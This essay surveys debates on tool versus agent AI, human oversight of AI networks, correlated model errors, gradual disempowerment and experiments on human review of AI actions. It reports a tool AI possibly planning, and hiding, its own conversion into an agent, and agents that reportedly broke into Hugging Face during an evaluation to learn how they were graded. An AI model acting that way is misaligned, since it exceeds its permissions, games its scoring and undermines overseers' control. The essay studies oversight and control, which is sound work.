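Gwern finds the same advantage at other levels. A program can spend more computation on the hard parts of a question and skip the easy ones, an adaptive trial can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, and a search program can design a better neural network than a person would. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and into positions that no human game had contained. A model that has studied only human games can go badly wrong when an opponent uses a tactic so bad that no person would have tried it. A tool may therefore be safe in that it takes no action, but still be unreliable outside routine use.

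However, most of these choices take place inside a computer, during training or while it works out an answer. AlphaGo could play any number of games against itself and then suggest a move to a human player. The program that tests materials could send its list of experiments to an engineer. Gwern gives good reasons to expect developers to train even AI advisers by trial and reward, but it doesn't follow that companies will let those advisers move money or send messages.

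Training of this kind would still remove a safeguard if the reward depended on how people responded to the advice. Gwern suspects that this has already happened to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. He assumes that Google constantly runs experiments on its users to increase use of the product, and notes that drivers who follow its directions change the traffic it measures. On this view, Google Maps is a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. He infers this from Google's commercial interests and does not document it, but the example shows how a product can come to be optimised for a goal its users cannot see.

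### A tool's best plan

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, considers what happens when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective one. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might be less explicit, and involve copying the software into another system or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

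In the comments, one reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would disobey if it created an agent to continue. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the suggesting, so the tool could suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent and then stop as instructed.

That reply is correct, but the post also claims that the tool would be "motivated" to bring the change about and might conceal it. This holds only if the tool's score depends on whether people carry out its plan. Drexler's adviser, scored only on the accuracy of its estimates, would have no such incentive. It could still honestly give the same advice. If a company asked for the cheapest way to pay three hundred invoices a day, connecting the software to the bank might be the cheapest way, and the finance manager might agree.

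Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from adding agency to a tool bit by bit, when every addition "seems like a good idea at the time". This requires neither scheming nor a very intelligent machine. A manager could give the software access to the supplier database in March, the email account in May and the bank account in July, and end up with an agent without ever deciding to have one.

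### The forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that intelligence in models such as GPT-4, like strength, is best understood as a property of the whole system. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter. Developers spent nearly all of the computation on *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text to predict what comes next. The result is a general problem-solver that any agent, human or artificial, can use. Barak estimated that this predictor would account for 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, with thin layers of adaptation on top. He argued that nobody could make trillions of small adjustments to a model if each had to wait for an action and its reward.

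Barak did not deny that people would build useful agents, or that these agents might be dangerous. He concluded that many agents with competing aims would probably share the same underlying intelligence, so no single agent would dominate, though he added that this "might not be safer".

His figure no longer holds for every system. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small beside pretraining, but the balance then changed. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to further training on a single base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company used more computation to train its coding agent after pretraining than the base model's pretraining had required. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency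 of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the leading developers.

Prediction still matters. Rush found in *A technical report on Composer 2* that base models with better predictions gain more from reinforcement learning. Barak was therefore right that agents build on what a predictor has learned, though he was wrong if he expected the layer above the predictor to stay thin.

Even in 2023, the small size of the agent layer was poor evidence that agents wouldn't displace assistants. A commenter replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition would push people to do so. If the agent layer needs only a thousandth of the computation, anyone with access to the predictor can add it with little extra computation.

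### Why firms might keep control

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agrees with Gwern about the human in the loop. If a person must review every action, the essay predicts, either the person will become a rubber stamp or a less safe product will win. It denies that this leaves people without control. Between reviewing everything and trusting the machine completely, there are many methods that engineers already use:

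- *Least privilege* gives a program access only to what its task needs.
- *Circuit breakers* stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold.
- Reversible actions let people undo what it has done.
- Audits and monitoring bring in a person when something looks wrong.

In the accounts department, these might be a €5,000 limit, an automatic halt after three payments to new accounts in an hour, and a day's delay before money leaves the bank. None of them adds 20 seconds to each step. The essay also proposes leaving very fast tasks to narrow automatic controls, as in nuclear reactors, while people run the system as a whole.

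Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo took the lead, Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that market forces did not work this way for social media. The harm from a recommendation system is harder to trace to its source than a car crash, and the company bears little of that harm. They also exclude military AI, so they do not answer Gwern's example of the drones.

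The survey by Pan and colleagues gives some support to the claim that firms want control. In 2025, 68 per cent of the deployed agents in their sample ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers gave up some capability to keep the agents reliable. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so the delay that Gwern considers crippling in share trading often hardly mattered. But the survey covered only 86 systems, many of them found through the researchers' own networks, and it closed in October 2025. Firms that restrict agents because they are unreliable may also loosen the restrictions as the agents improve. Under the market argument, firms would then be cautious about weak agents and less cautious about strong ones.

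Narayanan (2026) has since put a condition on the argument, maintaining in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that favours automation. They attribute the present emphasis on automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science, and think researchers could put more effort into teams of people and AI models. On their account, the pressure Gwern describes may still be real, but society would have some influence over its strength.

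### The 2012 forecasts in late 2026

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", and Yudkowsky replied that this was far from obvious. For some years Karnofsky's picture seemed right. The most general systems of 2023 mostly answered questions, which surprised people who had expected such general ability to require an agent.

It has since become a poor description of the leading systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that a model should complete half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon on software tasks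 rose from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was becoming difficult to measure the models' progress with the existing tests.

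Karnofsky wrongly predicted that AI would be built as a tool by default, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt it. Karnofsky's premise that programmers could separate planning from execution has held up better. Developers could have built systems that only report a plan, but most of the leading ones built systems that also carry it out.

Gwern's later forecast has held up well for software. Programmers can test code automatically and reverse many mistakes, so they lose little by letting an agent work alone. His broader claim that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems" has held up less well, because a system can learn from reward only if something can supply it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also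 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents have therefore displaced assistants fastest where a machine can check the result, and the case for keeping a person's judgement is stronger where it cannot. The range of work that machines can check may grow, since METR's earlier tests also became too easy.

### Whose goals?

The commercial success of agents does not show that they have goals of their own. Gwern's economic argument depends on agents doing what their owners want, since nobody would pay for one that did something else. An agent that pays invoices overnight has a goal in the sense that it selects steps towards a result, but the company chose the result and can change it. The goal would be the agent's own only if it persisted when the instructions changed and guided the agent's behaviour even where it interfered with the assigned task. Bengio and others argue that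 current training can produce such goals, but that claim needs separate evidence about training.

Recent incidents are harder to classify. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The agents may have been pursuing the assigned task by forbidden means, or training may have given them a lasting tendency to seek high scores, whatever their users want. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether agents still seek high scores when doing so spoils the work a user has asked for.

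People can lose control under either explanation, and they can also lose it to an agent that follows every instruction. A company might have an agent pay its bills and remove the clerks who approved payments because approval is slow. Within a few years, nobody on the staff might know how to recognise a forged invoice, even though the agent had no goal beyond paying the bills.

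## Designs that place people inside a network of humans and machines

Some designers hope to avoid both the delay of approving every payment and the loss of knowledge from approving none. They would make people part of the system that works out the answer, so that human expertise and values shape a decision from the start. The accounts clerk would work on doubtful invoices alongside other people and hundreds of agents, rather than approving payments at the end of the process, and the whole group would make the decision. Her control would then depend on how the group combines its members' views, and on what happens when its machines outnumber its people and work faster.

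### Kaplan's voters

In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, a white paper for the company iQ, Kaplan (2024) begins by criticizing how developers make language models safe. They train a model, then hire people to provoke it into harmful answers and correct it each time it gives one. Kaplan compares this to Whack-a-Mole, because a model can say endlessly many harmful things and users keep finding ways to get them, such as asking for weapon designs as background for a novel. He also objects to Constitutional AI, a method in which one AI polices another using written principles, because it makes AIs responsible for AI safety.

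His alternative is a network of people and AI agents. People customise the agents by teaching them their own knowledge and values. People and agents then solve problems through a shared "symbolic architecture", which represents the steps of the work as explicit goals, rules and results that people can read. Early AI programs such as the Logic Theorist, which proved mathematical theorems in 1956, also worked in readable steps.

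Suppose such a network receives the forged invoice for €4,800. One agent posts the goal of deciding whether to pay it, a second adds the task of checking the account number, and a third reports that the number has changed. The clerk adds that the supplier never mentioned a new bank. Anyone can read who contributed what and which rule determined the decision, though not how the agents reached their conclusions.

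Kaplan expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at any cognitive task, to come from many such agents working together, with no need to train a single enormous model. People would stay in charge by auditing the shared record and voting, along with their agents, on the system's ethics and behaviour. He wants millions of people to take part.

iQ has an interest in this argument. Kaplan presents the design as the fastest, safest and most profitable path to superintelligence, and refers readers to more than 1,800 pages of pending patents and design disclosures. The one result he cites for iQ's earlier systems is that a hedge fund using them ranked in the top ten in 2018. That is some evidence that the company can combine judgements profitably, but none that it can keep a powerful AI safe.

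### Rosenberg's linked conversations

Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, gives people a larger role. He wants a group to solve problems better than any of its members, human or AI, but a discussion works best with only about four to seven people. By ten or twelve it becomes a series of monologues, and above fifteen or twenty it becomes a presentation. Polls and prediction markets can include thousands of people, but they collect answers without the reasons behind them. They also tend to settle on the most popular view, even if it is wrong.

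Rosenberg's method, Conversational Swarm Intelligence, divides a large group into small ones that talk at the same time. Each small group has an AI "surrogate", which follows the discussion, picks out the main points and passes them to surrogates in other groups. Those surrogates then put the points to their own members in ordinary speech. He gives the example of 100 people in 14 groups of seven or eight. If someone in one group notices that a supplier's new bank is in the wrong country, members of the other groups can soon debate what that means.

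Rosenberg took the idea from animals. Honeybees choose a nest site by signalling for rival sites until support for one passes a threshold. In a school of fish, each fish responds only to its neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so news of a predator crosses the whole school. People cannot follow two conversations at once, so the surrogates provide the overlap. Rosenberg expects this design to reduce some common problems with meetings. Fourteen groups start with fourteen first ideas, so the first speaker has less influence, and a domineering member can dominate only one group. He reports that, in experiments, groups connected this way have outperformed both individuals and averaged surveys.

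People keep control under this design because the surrogates bring in no outside information. In an article for VentureBeat, Rosenberg wrote that the goal is to amplify human intellect rather than replace it, with human values "inherent at every level". He founded Unanimous AI, the company behind the method, so he has a commercial interest. Even so, his basic design comes closest to augmentation, since the network would produce nothing without people's contributions.

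The surrogates still influence the discussion because they select which points to pass on, and Rosenberg designed them to convey through wording and emphasis how strongly a group feels. In his example, each member hears six or seven people directly and more than ninety only through software. A surrogate that dropped an objection would change the outcome without adding any outside facts, and nobody in the receiving group would know. An auditor could detect this by comparing transcripts with what the surrogates passed on.

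Rosenberg also proposes hybrid groups in which AI agents take part as members with their own knowledge. The design no longer guarantees that human values are present, so they prevail only if the human members win the argument.

### Evans and colleagues' offices

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, take their model from institutions. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that even a single reasoning model does better when it simulates a debate between several points of view. They therefore expect powerful AI to come from societies of people and agents rather than from one giant mind.

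They think that training models on human feedback, today's main method of alignment, resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Societies of agents would need similar roles, with rules about what each may do.

Some of these roles would exist to check others. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI in the judicial branch might examine whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues compare this arrangement to the separation of powers in the American constitution, where no one regulates themselves. Without it, they say, regulators would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets against trading platforms that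 use AI to collude.

Evans and colleagues write, "Crucially, humans remain in the loop", but they do not specify which offices people must hold or who prevails when a person and a machine disagree. Their courtroom example makes this omission serious, because if a role works the same way whoever fills it, an institution can replace a human judge with an AI and carry on. They also describe a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its effect on the wider economy. They mean this example to show that a system can be more intelligent than its members, but it also shows how someone can take part in every transaction and still lack the knowledge needed to oversee the whole.

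### Opaque agents and a readable record

Kaplan defends using opaque agents by comparing them to human brains, which a society does not need to understand because it can make laws about what people do. This is a good argument when harm depends on an action that the network can block. For example, software can enforce a rule against payments to accounts less than thirty days old, regardless of why an agent attempts one.

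The argument is weaker when an agent's contribution is information. The record may show that an agent wrote "account number verified", but not whether it verified anything. If three more agents built on the same model agree, the record looks thorough even though all four may have made the same mistake. To check the number, an auditor would have to go outside the network and telephone the supplier.

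The record may also be too long for people to read. Suppose a network has 1,000 people and 99,000 agents, and each agent writes 100 words a minute. Together the agents write 9.9 million words a minute. If each person reads 250 words a minute and does nothing else, the people can read about 2.5 per cent of the record. They will probably miss a fraud that leaves a trace in only one message. If it leaves traces in 100 messages, people reading at random have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Transparency therefore helps against repeated misconduct, provided that readers recognise it. But if the agents write ten times as fast, the chance of seeing a trace falls to 22 per cent.

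Kaplan also claims that his system "remains safe even when humans can no longer keep pace". The four conditions for effective oversight show what would be left of the human role by then:

- *Causal power* is gone wherever the network acts before people can vote. They may still be able to change its rules for the future.
- *Epistemic access* shrinks to a small sample of the record, or to summaries that agents have written.
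- *Self-control* and *fitting intentions* can both survive, because being slow does not stop anyone from paying attention or wanting to prevent harm.

Sterz and colleagues point out that a person can have self-control without causal power or epistemic access. A thousand careful, well-meaning people could watch a network they neither understand nor affect, and their oversight would be nominal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could improve overseers' intentions, but better motivation would not give them more time to act.

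The network might still be safe. Kaplan writes that his designs can police bad agents that are faster and more intelligent than people. People cannot do this themselves, so software must do it, either by applying fixed rules or by using other AIs. If it uses AIs, Kaplan has returned to the arrangement he criticised in Constitutional AI. People could keep some control by setting the rules in advance, which puts them over the loop, but they would need a way to check whether the rules were working.

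He also admits that nothing guarantees the system's values will stay the same as it evolves. He promises only that they will match human values at first and that people can update them. To update them, people would have to notice that the values had changed, even though by then they could no longer follow what the network was doing.

### One per cent of the vote

Voting looks like a firmer safeguard because it does not require people to read everything. Kaplan would give a vote to all participating people "and their associated AI agents". Suppose the 1,000 people and 99,000 agents have one vote each on whether to stop telephoning suppliers whose account numbers change. The proposal needs more than 50,000 votes to pass.

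The people hold 1 per cent of the votes. However they vote, the proposal fails if 49,000 or fewer agents support it and passes if more than 50,000 do. The people can decide the result only when between about 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the agents support the proposal. Even then, they must mostly agree with each other, because a split of 600 to 400 gives them a net effect of only 200 votes.

How often such near-ties occur depends on how the agents vote. If every agent tossed a fair coin, the total would typically fall within a few hundred votes of an even split, and the people, voting together, could decide almost every question. If each agent instead had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, about 50,490 would do so on average, and the people could change the result on only about one question in a thousand. Even a slight lean shared by all the agents would therefore leave the people with almost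 no influence, and agents that come from the same model are likely to share one.

Some agents might not vote for their owners' views. People would control the network completely if each had 99 agents that always voted as she wished, but a company that owned 60,000 of the agents would control it instead. Evans and colleagues note that agents can also copy themselves, so under equal voting anyone with enough computing power could create a majority. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents. With one trillion agents, people would hold about 0.8 per cent of the votes.

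### How much independent judgement a network contains

The hope that a large majority of agents would be right more often than people depends on individual mistakes in a crowd, which tend to cancel out. Correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases, do not cancel.

Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and each has variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

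σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the judges were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. The number of independent judges who would do as well as the actual group is therefore

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 3 judges | 1,000 judges | 99,000 judges |
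|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses a measured value from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The value of 0.3 used above therefore understates the correlation between the agents' errors, and consulting all three models adds little to consulting one.

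These figures suggest that equal voting would be a poor way to use the network even if only accuracy mattered. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 people are equivalent to 9.9 independent judges, while the 99,000 agents, at 0.77, are equivalent to 1.3. If each person were as accurate as each agent, and the two groups' errors were unrelated, the best weighted average would give people 88 per cent of the weight. If an agent's typical error were only a third the size of a person's, people should still get 46 per cent. However, people who consult the same models before voting will come to share the models' mistakes, and their votes will lose much of this value. The calculation applies only to questions with a correct answer. When a vote concerns values, the case for counting people rests on whose interests are at stake.

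Using models from many companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair of models from companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

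This is a problem for the auditors that Evans and colleagues propose. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A labour department's AI could approve a biased hiring decision for the same reason. In simulated job markets, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Because the firms' rankings were often alike, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random.

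### Vetoes and variety

A network could protect its human minority by requiring two majorities, one of people and one of agents. The people could then block any proposal, however many agents joined. This restores their causal power, but only over proposals they see in time and understand. Suppose a panel of twelve spends an hour on each disputed proposal. If the 1,000 people each work six hours a day, they can consider 500 proposals. If the network makes a million decisions a day, they can consider only one in 2,000, and someone must choose which ones. If agents make that choice, they can keep a harmful decision away from the people without overruling them.

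A veto also protects whatever is already in place. If the network's values drift through thousands of small decisions, people may have no single proposal to reject. They would need the power to reopen old rules as well as block new ones, perhaps by having each grant of authority expire unless a human majority renews it. Anyone who wins over a minority of a few hundred people could also use the veto to delay an urgent repair or demand favours. The network might therefore need a separate emergency procedure, which agents or their owners could then misuse.

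A designer who wants more varied agents may have to accept some less accurate ones, because the most accurate models make the most similar mistakes. For a large group, the variance of the average is roughly ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors and σ² is the variance of each model's error. If a designer replaces models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with a more varied set at 0.5, but each new model has a variance of 1.5σ², the variance of the average falls only from 0.77σ² to 0.75σ². Giving some agents different evidence, such as the supplier's telephone records, may help more than buying models from different companies.

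Mixed panels of people could also add more independent knowledge, as long as they reach a view before they see the agents' conclusions. These safeguards take time and money, and a company can remove any of them once it finds that the network runs well enough without people.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people, so removing people might have consequences far beyond one network. Some human influence is explicit, as when people vote or boycott a company, but much of it is implicit. For example, a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its rulers think of them.

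AI could weaken people's implicit influence by offering a cheaper substitute for their participation, and their explicit influence would probably weaken as a result. Workers in the United States receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. If machines also replaced that government's soldiers and police, there would be no people in those jobs to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

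They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so a belief that ruined its holders tended to die out with them. If AIs could produce and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea might survive without human followers.

These systems may not correct each other. The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues share Brynjolfsson's worry that the recipients would then depend on whoever paid them. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. People could lose the ability to influence what happens to them even if no AI sought power and each company, voter and official made a sensible choice.

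The three network designs differ in how long they would need people. Rosenberg's basic version cannot work without them, so whoever runs it has a reason to keep them talking. Adding AI members with their own knowledge weakens that reason. In Kaplan's version, people "help bootstrap" the system by teaching it their expertise and values. Once it has learned these, the network no longer needs human voters to work, though its owners may keep the vote out of principle or because the law requires it. The design that Evans and colleagues describe would also stop needing people if machines could fill every role in it.

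Laws could reserve certain decisions for people, and Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their proposals. But they regard such limits as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit when it costs them more profit, and countries that accept the cost may lose ground to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Such delegates might be fast enough, but the person would still need a way to tell whether hers represented her well.

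### Who would hold the power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a reader of the paper, is the fullest critical reply. The writer accepts that most people could lose influence but disputes that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies, land and computers, and would receive the income from them. If AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. The writer therefore thinks extreme concentration of power among a few owners and officials is more likely, and estimates that the disempowerment of all people by AIs that faithfully serve their users is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

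A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argued that most shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, yet still receive the profits. The commenter asked for a concrete story in which the shareholders lose their purchasing power and nobody else gains it. One of the paper's co-authors replied that, of the assumptions protecting people, he expected the one about AI rights to matter most and to start failing first. If so, the outcome depends partly on whether laws allow AIs to own property.

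Ownership has not always preserved power. In a podcast interview posted by Robert Wilbin, the paper's co-author David Duvenaud pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. But factory owners and ministers took over their power, so these examples are better evidence that owners can lose control than that all humans will, though the difference may not matter much to a clerk who has lost their job and owns no shares.

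Critics also argue that good AI advisers would prevent the problem, since people could ask whether a policy would leave them powerless. A reply to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, maintains that corrigibility, roughly a disposition in AI systems to let people correct them, would solve exactly this sort of problem. Another commenter on the original paper doubted that obedient systems would be enough. A person may want to keep a comfortable belief or avoid a difficult argument, and an AI that respects those wishes will not warn her very forcefully. If it overrides them for her own good, it is no longer simply under her control.

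*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might serve them better than they could serve themselves. The results might be better, and such a system could even satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition by responding to human reasons. But their tracing condition would still require someone who understood what the system could do and could answer for its effects. It's unclear who that would be if everyone had handed over their decisions because the subject was too difficult.

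The notes also suggest that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives a reason to expect a response. Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Technologies have always provoked resistance, and people may act on what they expect AI to do before it does it, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

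Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think it would become less effective as people became less necessary. Both views could be right at different times. For example, a strike by the accounts department is a serious threat while only the clerks can pay the suppliers, but the company can let the strike go on once AI agents can make the payments.

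## Experiments on one person working with or checking an AI

Once an agent can do a clerk's work, a company's need for clerks depends partly on what they still add. Researchers can measure this by giving the same cases to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people with the AI's help. They can also plant errors and count how many of them people catch.

### Pairs against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them tested older kinds of AI, not models that generate text. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so Vaccaro and her co-authors could make two comparisons. They compared the pair with the person alone, and then with whichever of the two did better alone. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which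 is roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, the person and the AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. If accuracy among clerks had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the AI would raise a clerk's accuracy by about 6 points, but the pair would fall about 2 points short of the better partner working alone. A company that knew which partner was better, and cared only about average performance, would on average have done best to use that partner alone.

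The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, with a *g* of +0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

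The difference lies in how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If the two made unrelated mistakes and people kept any answer on which both agreed, a person and the AI would disagree about nearly half of the hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in about seven out of ten of those disagreements. People had to choose correctly at least that often to match the AI, but their results imply that they did so only about six times in ten. With the birds, when exactly one of the two was right, people chose correctly nearly nine times in ten, whereas always trusting themselves would have worked only about six times in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust someone else's answer. This matters for oversight because people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in their study.

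The type of task also made a difference. Pairing people with AI led to a loss when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). It seemed to lead to a gain when the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture (+0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no significant effect. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI different parts of the task in advance.

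Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new to the analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Dividing the work was now associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

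The second average is much less reliable than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also left out work that had not yet passed peer review, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

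The older experiments can also be read more hopefully, because most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two working alone (+0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero). When people received explanations without feedback, the pair clearly did worse (−0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about the ten papers may account for the difference.

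A company can't decide whether to keep an overseer from these averages alone, because an overseer's job is to catch rare, serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that including people may be worthwhile even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent a few disasters. Testing whether people do prevent disasters requires a different kind of experiment.

### Planting a dangerous command

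Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured whether people would approve a dangerous command from an AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran.

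Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that decides whether to block an action. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier caught 937 (89.0 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
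| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the human tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent), 0.6 of a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

At their own detection rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught only 6. They did best on commands that the classifier could already recognise, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless to people and software alike. Correlated errors, which weaken a committee of similar models, can also weaken the combination of a person and a machine.

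The result affects when human review is worth its cost. Suppose that one command in ten thousand is dangerous and that checking each command costs 20 cents in staff time. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands is worth paying if each would cause a loss of more than about €15,000. If a classifier is already in place and the reviewer raises the share caught by only 0.6 of a percentage point, the loss has to exceed about €350,000. On these figures, it makes sense to reserve human review for a few very consequential actions. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

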